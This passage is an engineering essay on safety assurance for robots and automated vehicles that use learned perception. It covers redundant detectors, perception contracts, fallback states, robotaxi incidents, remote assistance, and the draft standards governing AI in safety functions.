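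The paper's "independence" means only that neither function uses the other's output. In the tests, both came from one driving model with the same camera and lidar inputs, so glare could still affect both. Suppose that the lane boundaries are wrong and the learned detector has also missed an obstacle. Wrong boundaries cause a crash by themselves 10% of the time, a missed obstacle always causes one unless the safety layer brakes, and wrong boundaries make the safety layer dismiss the obstacle half the time. The crash probability is then 10% with Perception Simplex and

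0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 55%

with Synergistic Simplex. The paper calls the added risk marginal and points out that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. It compares correct lane detection to working brakes, which every such design has to assume. But engineers can list how brakes fail, and a lane error that would be harmless for steering on an empty road becomes dangerous when the safety layer uses it to dismiss an obstacle.

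### Several networks instead of one

Developers can also run several learned detectors and stop the robot if any of them reports a person. Suppose each of two detectors dangerously misses a person in one out of 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, both miss the person in one out of a million encounters.

This calculation is very sensitive to common causes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability q_cc that one cause defeats both barriers from their remaining independent failure probabilities, q₁ and q₂. The probability that both fail is then

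q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂.

| Share of each detector's failures with a common cause | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

At a share of 10%, redundancy loses most of its benefit, as it does for hardware, and a third detector adds almost nothing.

Detectors can fail together even if they have no component in common, because some scenes are hard for all of them. Suppose one encounter in 100 is difficult, and that each detector independently misses the person in 10% of the difficult encounters and never otherwise. Each still fails in one encounter out of 1,000, but both fail in

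0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of encounters, the same as with a common-cause share of 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about diverse systems generally. They add that difficult cases do not seem to become rare as developers examine more of them, and call simply multiplying the failure rates "naive".

The classic evidence comes from conventional software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 versions of one program shared far more failures than independence would predict. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that each version was very reliable on its own. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson) answers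 that the experiment examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. A second version may therefore still be useful, but the result rules out multiplying the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

There is less evidence for neural networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) measured correlations between the errors of vision networks and concluded that developers cannot assume these errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. The paper describes these results as preliminary and not directly applicable to physically different sensors, such as a camera and a radar. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measuring how well detectors cover each other's errors for individual objects. This is more informative than comparing whole images, because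 two detectors can both make an error in one image without missing the same person.

Using different sensors probably helps more than using different networks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that independence is a reasonable assumption when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera but a radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when a calibration error shifts the positions while every sensor appears healthy. In the warehouse, a knock that tilts the mast could shift the camera and lidar together.

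Measuring shared misses directly is slow. By the rule of three, showing that they occur in at most one in a million encounters takes about three million representative encounters without a shared miss.

### Building the error into the controller

The remaining approach keeps the learned perception but establishes how wrong it can be. A perception contract gives, for each true state x of the machine and its surroundings, a set M(x) of outputs that the perception component may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

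- **Conformance:** in the intended environment, the component's actual output is always in M(x).
- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its command keeps the machine in a set of safe states from which it can remain safe.

Engineers can use such a contract in a proof before the machine operates, but the machine itself does not know x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse the contract. From the output y, their method finds every state that could have produced it,

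M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

and the controller then acts as if the riskiest of these safe states were the true one.

Suppose the warehouse network's distances are always within 15% of the true ones. If it reports a worker at 4 m, the worker could be anywhere from 4/1.15 = 3.5 m to 4/0.85 = 4.7 m away, so the robot acts as if the distance were 3.5 m. The proof requires that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking but harder to justify for steering between two pallets, because moving away from one brings the robot closer to the other.

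Miao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used two neural networks for perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened journeys by an average of only 2.8%.

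With the same perception networks, the recovery rate ranged from six of 15 scenarios to all 15, depending on the steering controller. In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the calculated set, so conformance did not hold. The team had estimated the sets with another neural network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states. On test data, the sets contained 91.2% of the true states. At ten outputs a second, an 8.8% failure rate would mean nearly one failure of the contract every second. A cautious correction can therefore prevent many accidents, but this result is far from the evidence that a SIL requires.

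A perception contract also cannot avoid the problem of missed obstacles. Suppose the camera network occasionally reports an empty aisle when a worker is 1 m ahead. The contract has to include this error to conform to the network's behaviour, but then a worker at 1 m is always among the states that could have produced "empty aisle", and the robot has to stop whenever the aisle looks empty. The contract becomes useful again if another sensor, which could be the scanner, rules out the nearby worker. The contract could then cover the accuracy of positions further away.

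Contracts also depend on the environment. Peper and colleagues note that earlier work on contracts had not examined what happens when images come from a different source than those used to build the model.

### What geometry cannot detect

The strongest objection to relying on simple sensing is that many hazards can't be identified by checking whether something is in the way. A lidar can detect a traffic light's post but not whether the light is red, and a child at the kerb but not whether the child is about to run.

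| Hazard in the warehouse | What simple sensing provides | What learned perception could add |
|---|---|---|
| A pallet or crouching worker in the path | Enough to stop in time, within the sensor's limits | A route around the obstacle |
| A load hanging above the scanner's plane | Enough, if a lidar covers that height | Whether the load is about to move |
| A forklift crossing ahead | Its position and speed | Where it is likely to turn |
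| A worker about to step out from behind a pallet | Nothing until part of the worker is visible | Warning from earlier sightings or nearby activity |
| A red light at a crossing | The position of the post | The colour of the light |
| A worker waving the robot away from a spill | The position of a person | The meaning of the gesture |

Engineers can turn some of these hazards into simpler ones. The red light could send the robot a radio signal, and the robot could stop if the signal disappears. The robot can also assume that anyone in view may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s, instead of predicting who will run. This assumption raised the required distance to 4.26 m.

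Hidden workers cost more speed. Suppose the robot must be able to stop within 0.5 m whenever someone could step out from behind a pallet. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², its speed v has to satisfy

0.3v + v²/4 ≤ 0.5,

so it can pass the pallet at no more than about 0.9 m/s, less than half its normal speed. A learned network that knew when nobody was there could save that time, but the saving would then depend on the network being right.

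A warehouse operator may accept these restrictions, but they are much less practical for a car, because someone on a city pavement could nearly always step in front of it. A car also has to interpret signs, gestures and the behaviour of other drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders, a hazard that can arise even if the robotaxi never hits anything. For the hazards that remain, engineers have to rely on learned understanding to some extent or keep the machine out of situations where those hazards arise.

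### Trusting AI components as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the established practice for aircraft and nuclear plants, which they call the dependability perspective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Strong assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of the critical components, because testing alone would take too long.
2. Nobody has that understanding of large learned components.
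3. Therefore, safety should depend on these components as little as possible, and simpler components that engineers do understand should guard them.

The paper supports the first premise with a comparison. If a system has run for n hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is about even. If they also have good reason to believe the design has no dangerous faults, they can expect roughly another 10n hours without failure. Conventional development provides such reasons, while developers of a learned component mostly have its test results.

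In the opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to assure the learned components themselves through better data, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views and describe a spectrum between them.

They also concede that although conventional software can check a planned action against a model of the surroundings, often only learned perception can build an adequate model. A drone that must stay within a fixed area is easy to guard because ordinary navigation equipment can determine where it is. A self-driving car is much harder to guard. An emergency brake with simple sensing deals mainly with forward collisions, but one US study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against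 sideways collisions at intersections.

One reply is that the cause of a crash hardly matters in the last second, because the only possible responses are to brake or swerve. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a set of simple guards might work on this basis, if someone can show that the set always chooses a suitable response. But simple guards tend to react late and abruptly, and more sensitive ones raise more false alarms.

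Their compromise resembles the layers of protection in a nuclear plant, where a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a separate shutdown system is the last resort. In the warehouse, a second learned system could slow the robot near people the first missed, and the scanner would stop it if both failed. If the robot runs continuously, meets 60 people an hour, and one network misses one person in 1,000, the scanner has to stop it about every 17 hours. If both networks miss the same person in only one encounter out of 10,000, the scanner has to stop it about once a week. The safety case can count this reduction in abrupt stops as a benefit of the second network without relying on that network to prevent injuries.

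Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD, after the operational design domain. The warehouse robot could use a long, narrow protective field in the aisles and a short, wide one at lower speed near the packing stations. The component that chooses the field needs as much assurance as the guards. On a public road it might have to use learned perception, but in a warehouse it could use markers in the floor.

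## What counts as a safe state when stopping is dangerous

The warehouse robot has an easy safe state. Once it is standing still and springs hold its brakes on, it needs no power, sensors or software to stay safe. Stopping is more dangerous for many other machines. A drone falls if its motors stop, and other drivers may run into a car that stops on a motorway.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

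Engineers use several terms for how a machine behaves after a fault, but often leave them undefined. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) proposes definitions based on whether the system stays in a safe state, and whether and how well it still performs its function.

| Term | Behaviour after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
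| Fail-operational | Performs its function as well as normal, safely | A second steering motor takes over the full load |
| Fail-degraded | Performs its function less well, but safely | An engine's limp-home mode limits the speed |
| Fail-safe | Stops performing its function and enters a defined, safe condition | The warehouse robot brakes and stays where it is |
| Fail-unsafe | Cannot maintain a safe state | A car on a motorway loses both steering motors |

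The right term depends on which part of the machine it describes. If one of two steering motors fails by turning freely instead of jamming, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can provide all the steering force needed, and fail-degraded if it can provide only some of it. The term also depends on which faults occur, so steering that keeps working after one motor fails may still be fail-unsafe when both fail.

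For automated vehicles, the usual target after a failure is a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that brings the vehicle to this condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) warn in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a manoeuvre does not necessarily make the risk acceptable. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane may be in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

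### Stopping five machines

| Machine | Fallback | What must keep working | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot at 2 m/s | Brake to a standstill | Brakes | 1.3 s |
| Car at 30 m/s on a motorway | Stop in the lane or on the hard shoulder | Brakes, steering, detection of the lane and obstacles | At least 10 s |
| Delivery drone 60 m up | Descend at 2 m/s and land | Rotors, balance control, measurement of height and position | 30 s |
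| Walking humanoid robot | Put both feet down, then kneel or sit | Joint motors, balance sensors and control | A few seconds |
| Surgical robot | Hold the arm still until staff withdraw the instruments | Joint brakes or motors, and a way to release the arm | Possibly minutes |

If the drone's motors stopped at 60 m, it would hit the ground about 3.5 seconds later at 34 m/s, ignoring air resistance. *Beyond Fail-Safe* (Bhanot, 2026), an article for software developers, suggests that a drone in heavy rain should first fly lower using only GPS and inertial sensors, then land vertically if the problem gets worse. But GPS can't show whether someone is standing underneath. The operator would need a working downward-facing sensor, or a route with landing sites that people cannot enter.

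Bhanot recommends freezing a surgical robot's arm. This prevents sudden movement, but the patient keeps breathing, so tissue may move against a rigid instrument. The frozen arm is therefore only a temporary safe state, and staff need a way to remove the instruments without relying on the failed software.

An emergency stop button that only cuts a humanoid robot's power could injure someone, because the robot can fall before anyone has time to intervene. If its mass is concentrated 1 m above its feet and its ankles go limp while it is leaning by 1°, it will be leaning by 30° about 1.3 seconds later. A fall that lowers a 60 kg robot's centre of mass by 0.8 m releases about as much energy as the robot has when running at 4 m/s. Bhanot suggests locking the joints in a stable position, but a robot in the middle of a step may first have to put its foot down.

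The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing safety requirements for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have legs or balance on wheels. The standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A separate second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their operations.

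By mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version with a starting date of January 2026. According to the original proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balanced robots, and the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around. *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, December 2026) reported that standards for humanoids were still in development, although one research firm expected manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

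### Ten seconds on a motorway

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 3 m/s² takes

30 / 3 = 10 s and 30² / (2 × 3) = 150 m

to stop. If the road bends with a radius of 1 km and the car goes straight on, it ends up about 11 m from the centre of its lane. With 0.85 m to spare on each side, it begins to leave the lane after only 1.5 seconds. The fallback therefore has to steer, and to know where the lane is, throughout the stop. It also has to detect obstacles ahead.

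Harder braking shortens the stop but endangers the traffic behind. At 8 m/s², the car stops in under 4 seconds and 56 m. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard needs a gap of 45 m to avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the following driver still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap needed is about 5 m. Brettin and colleagues describe their earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, simply braking in a straight line was unsafe.

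Kröger and Brettin (2026) say in *Automated vehicles* that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop. But the car may have to cross other lanes to reach it, so the fallback also needs to find a gap in the traffic, and a second failure halfway across could leave the car somewhere worse. If the car instead drives 2 km to the next exit at 20 m/s, it needs nearly all its driving abilities for another 100 seconds.

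This weakens the idea of bounded failure. The warehouse robot stops within 1.3 seconds of a stop command, whatever the camera network outputs. A similar bound for the car holds only if the fallback can perceive the road for at least 10 seconds. Low sun that blinds the main cameras may also blind the fallback's. As the route to safety gets longer, the fallback relies more on the abilities that have just failed and becomes harder to keep simple enough to verify.

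Engineers can reduce this dependence by planning the stop before anything fails. Stolte and colleagues describe a research vehicle in which the normal driving system continuously produces an emergency path and a speed limit for each point along it. A separate system called Safe Halt follows this path and its speed limits in an emergency stop, much as Black-Box Simplex falls back on a stored sequence of commands. Traffic will have moved 10 seconds after the path is planned, even though the lane won't have, and a vehicle drifting sideways at 1 m/s can cross a 3.5 m lane in 3.5 seconds. The fallback therefore still needs to measure the car's own position and detect obstacles.

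Developers can also keep a system out of places where it could not stop safely. Kröger and Brettin suggest that an automated car should not drive on a road where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave it at unacceptable risk, even if it can handle the road when everything works. A long bridge without a hard shoulder might be an example. The fallback's abilities, as well as the main system's, would then limit the operational design domain.

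### A ladder of fallback states

Few failures require the most drastic response, so designers often define several fallback states. Bhanot's example has three states: normal driving, a degraded mode with lower speed and longer following distances, and a minimal risk manoeuvre. A fault score rises by 1.5 points per second while a sensor reports a fault and falls by 1 point per second otherwise. The car enters degraded mode at 3 points and starts the manoeuvre at 6.

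Explicit thresholds like these let engineers find problems by calculation. With a constant fault, the car takes 2 seconds to enter degraded mode and travels 60 m in that time at motorway speed. A fault that flickers rapidly and is present less than 40% of the time never triggers any response, because the score falls at least as much as it rises. The sample program also returns from the manoeuvre to degraded mode when the score drops below 6, so the car could abandon a stop halfway to the hard shoulder. Bhanot offers the program only as a simple illustration, but a real design needs the same checks.

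Suppose a car has a camera network and a lidar system, either of which can find the lane and obstacles ahead. It also has a side radar for changing lanes and two steering motors, either of which can steer alone. The brakes are assumed to work. Designers could define the following ladder, in which the car uses the first state whose entry condition holds:

| State | Entry condition | Combinations |
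|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | All five parts work | 1 |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | The camera network or lidar, the side radar, and at least one steering motor work | 8 |
| Stop in the lane | The camera network or lidar and at least one steering motor work | 9 |
| Brake in a straight line | Any other case | 14 |

Each of the five parts either works or has failed, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the table covers them all. For each one, engineers have to check that the working parts are enough for the chosen state, and that the car can still move to a lower state in time if another part fails during the manoeuvre. A computer can do this for much larger systems. Thirty parts give about a billion combinations, but a model checker can often check many of them at once.

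Even with every combination covered, fourteen lead to straight-line braking, which may be dangerous. None of them results from a single failure, but dense fog could disable the camera network and the lidar together. Engineers would have to show that these combinations are rare enough, or add another sensor or steering motor.

It is also hard to know whether the list of possible failures is complete. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including flash ice, power failure and interference by passengers. In two brainstorming sessions, they and other specialists worked out what might follow from five of them. In most cases the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. Stolte and colleagues note that one combination of faults that isn't covered is enough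 to invalidate a claim about the whole system, and that knowing all the combinations is "challenging to say the least".

Above all, the ladder responds only to detected failures. If the camera network misses a cyclist and no monitor raises an alarm, all five parts seem to work and the car stays in normal driving.

### When a machine loses its authority to act

A machine may also have to stop because someone withdraws its permission to continue. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard. The machine may be working perfectly with nobody nearby, so its action can be safe but unauthorised. Stopping midway through the action can still create a risk.

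Suppose the warehouse robot has lifting forks, and a supervisor cancels its job while a pallet is half over the edge of a shelf. The pallet may fall if the robot freezes, but if the robot finishes placing it, it acts for several more seconds without permission for the original job. Gill-Lakhowal recommends defining approved exit states in advance. For example, the supervisor's authorisation could include permission to finish placing a pallet within five seconds of a cancellation, but not to pick up another. The robot's wheels would still stop at once for a hazard, such as a person entering the scanner's protective field.

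Existing industrial standards for machine states and batch processes may already define some exits, but engineers need to check which situations they cover. Gill-Lakhowal also suggests testing the machine by withdrawing authority at random moments and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. Random tests can easily miss a short dangerous period. If stopping would drop the pallet during half a second of a 20-second lift, each test has a 2.5% chance of hitting that period. Testers would need 119 lifts for a 95% chance of hitting it, so they should also target the moments when the load changes support.

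### When the prescribed response causes harm

In three incidents between 2023 and 2026, robotaxis caused harm or disruption by carrying out a response meant to reduce risk.

| Incident | What the system detected | How it responded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | A collision, which it misclassified as a side impact | Pulled over after stopping | The car dragged a pedestrian about 6 m |
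| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Traffic lights without power | Cars stopped and asked remote staff for confirmation | Stationary cars blocked traffic and emergency services |
| Baidu Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | A suspected system failure | At least 100 cars stopped | Passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours |

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise collision from investigation reports that the company commissioned. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 8.3 m/s, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. The collision software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over, dragging her at up to 3.4 m/s. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but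 the system did not classify or track them after the collision.

The car stopped early only because its wheels slipped against her body, which triggered a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was a functional insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 covers. According to Carrier Management (2024), the consultancy Exponent found that the car could have made an emergency stop in place. Cruise later recalled its software because the collision subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

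Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen to pull over quickly because robotaxis had been criticized for blocking traffic. The San Francisco power cut later showed that this criticism had some basis.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve stranded cars at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked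 firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

SFCTA counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, while ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so these figures probably include some cars more than once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

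Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops and that minor collisions occurred. Gioino (2026) describes passengers trapped on overpasses for up to two hours, and Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

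The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of the Waymo and Apollo Go cars needed to get out of the way. No single rule about stopping or pulling over would have been right in all three incidents. The San Francisco and Wuhan incidents also show that a safe state for one car may not be safe for a fleet, because a hundred stationary robotaxis can block the roads that ambulances and other robotaxis need. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS points out, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

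### Remote human help

A remote operator can supply judgement that the machine lacks, but usually not within seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 30 m/s, a car travels 15 m during a 500-millisecond round trip. If the operator also takes 3 seconds to understand the scene, the car travels 105 m before it receives advice. In the Cruise collision, remote staff connected within 5 seconds, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

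The number of remote agents also limits how many vehicles can get help at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. If each vehicle needed help for 30 seconds once an hour, an average of 25 agents would be busy. But if 500 cars asked for help at the same moment, the last would wait 3.5 minutes for a response. An event that affects many cars at once, such as a power cut, can therefore overwhelm a team that is large enough on an ordinary day. Axios reports that the San Francisco blackout also knocked out mobile networks. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff trying to reach Waymo waited on hold for up to 53 minutes.

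A remote operator's answer can be wrong even when it is prompt. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies, describes a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. Remote staff may also have few ways to move a stranded car. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph (about 0.9 m/s) but had never done so outside training.

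Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical to rely on a human when the automated system was meant to eliminate human error. After a stop, the operator has to work out why the car stopped, whether the cause has gone and whether moving would be more dangerous than staying. The operator often has to judge this using the sensors that may have failed. Sometimes moving and staying both carry an unacceptable risk.

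Remote help is more useful once a machine is in a stable condition than for getting it there. Brettin and colleagues consider a car that needs a remote driver to get through roadworks. If the connection fails there, both the remote driver and the automated system may be unable to stop the car safely. They propose allowing remote driving only if the car has a dedicated onboard system that can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection.

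## What standards and assessors accept

Assessors can already accept a learned component that stays outside the safety function, but standards committees are still deciding what to require of one inside it. Much of their work uses a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. The classification grades an AI component by how well engineers can assure the technology and by what the component does in the safety system.

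### Technology classes and usage levels

A technology belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards, as they can with a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand. In Class II, the existing standards meet only some functional-safety needs, but engineers can identify additional methods to meet the rest. In Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods, and ISO/IEC knew of no suitable ones when it published the report.

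One component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are in Class I because engineers can review them like any other software, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

To justify a learned model, engineers consider how its data is collected, how it is trained and how it produces outputs. For each stage, they define the properties they want, choose methods for achieving them, and set acceptance criteria, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty. They must then argue that a model meeting these criteria makes the overall risk acceptable.

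The classification is therefore partly circular. Engineers can't tell that the camera network is in Class II until they have found methods that reduce its risk enough, and by then they have written much of the safety argument. The class may also depend on the task. The same network might be in Class II for detecting standing adults in a well-lit test area and in Class III for detecting everyone in a busy warehouse.

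The usage level describes the component's role. The examples here are illustrations, not ISO/IEC's own.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions about its function | A camera network triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make such decisions | A network checks the scanner for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A language model writes the speed-cap program |
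| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions possible | A language model proposes test layouts |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the robot near people, and a scanner stops it |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer predicts tomorrow's orders |

ISO/IEC's example table combines the levels and classes as follows:

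| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | An "appropriate set of requirements" | No suitable methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The table's Class II entry doesn't contain the requirements themselves, so engineers have to work them out for each usage level from general principles of risk reduction and the literature that ISO/IEC reviews. The last row is very permissive by comparison. A network that nobody can analyse and that keeps learning while the machine runs is acceptable at level D, as long as it cannot affect the safety function.

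### Three designs for the warehouse robot

A learned planner behind the laser scanner can change how often a safety system has to act, which is ISO/IEC's example of level C. This is true even though the scanner's wiring to the brakes bypasses the planner, an arrangement that looks like level D.

Suppose the robot has a single-channel brake circuit that checks itself every 10 seconds, and the scanner stops the robot every 20 minutes. The circuit checks itself 120 times per stop, more than the 100 that Hauke and colleagues consider sufficient. The planner is then retrained, with no change to the brakes or the scanner, and the robot now passes closer to people and triggers the scanner every four minutes. The circuit now checks itself only 24 times per stop, and by Hauke and colleagues' figures its probability of failure is about 10% higher.

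A Class III planner is acceptable at level D but has no recognised route to acceptance at level C. Designers could argue for level D by limiting the planner's influence. For example, a short conventional program could lock the brakes after three scanner stops in an hour and keep them locked until a person releases them. The demand on the brake circuit would then have a known maximum, whatever the planner had learned.

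A learned person-detector that triggers the brakes is at level A1 if the safety case relies on it. It must then meet the additional requirements if it is in Class II, and ISO/IEC offers no way to accept it if it is in Class III. The same network is at level C if the scanner alone provides the necessary protection and the network only adds to it. The level therefore depends on the network's role in the safety case as well as on the wiring.

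A learned monitor is harder to classify. ISO/IEC uses diagnostics as its example of level A2, but notes that the evaluation can change if the diagnostic is critical to safety. A monitor that records possible errors for later maintenance fits A2 well. But if its alarm is all that stops the robot when the camera network misses a person, the monitor makes the safety decision, and A1 seems the better description even if the monitor is labelled a diagnostic.

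### IEC 61508 edition 3 and its unfinished companion

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still current. IEC circulated a draft of the new Part 3, on software, to national committees in February 2025. Genorma's standards listing, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, still describes the new edition as in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the close of the final vote on Part 1. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

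The new edition addresses AI mainly by defining its scope. The 2025 draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It gives no equivalent route for Class III software. Under a note in the draft, a safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to hardware running software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore have a processor with a valid SIL claim running a person-detector that cannot have one.

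According to Genorma, the edition also clarifies the difference between a required SIL and an achieved systematic capability. Systematic capability is a grade for how well an element's development protects against systematic failures. A supplier might earn a high grade for the software that runs a network, but the robot's complete safety function would still need its own assessment.

Several other changes affect learned systems without mentioning them:

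- The software part adds requirements on regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*. This could be expensive for developers who retrain a network often.
- The hardware part adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, as Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists.
- Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* includes a revised annex on "proven in use" evidence, the standard's term for a justification from operating experience.

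TS 22440 is not ready either. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part sets requirements for AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. So the requirements apply to the scanner behind the learned planner as well as to a learned person-detector. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, the vote on a committee draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development.

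If IEC publishes edition 3 before TS 22440 is final, the standard may cover a company's Class II network only in combination with that unfinished document. An assessor could work from the draft, but two assessors might reasonably demand different evidence. According to BSI, TS 22440 was started because the lack of comprehensive requirements makes AI difficult for industries to adopt.

### Rules for road vehicles

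ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in series-production road vehicles. According to Standard.no's *ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2024), it addresses dangerous behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies. An output insufficiency is a shortfall in what an AI element produces, such as a missed pedestrian.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how the specification works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers divide the vehicle's safety requirements among its components, including the AI system. If the AI developers find that a network cannot meet its share, the engineers have to revise the design around it.

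A similar process for the warehouse robot might start with its stopping distance. The robot needs 4.26 m of clear floor when someone is walking towards it. If the camera network may take up to half a second to detect a person, the robot and the person get 1.8 m closer in that time. The network must therefore detect, within half a second, anyone who comes within about 6.1 m. Developers can turn this into requirements for the training images, such as including enough crouching workers at that distance. If tests show that the network fails in dim aisles, engineers can install lamps or lower the robot's speed there.

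Abbaspour and colleagues list the other inputs to such requirements, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses of the AI system, and insufficiencies discovered in operation. The list can therefore keep growing after release.

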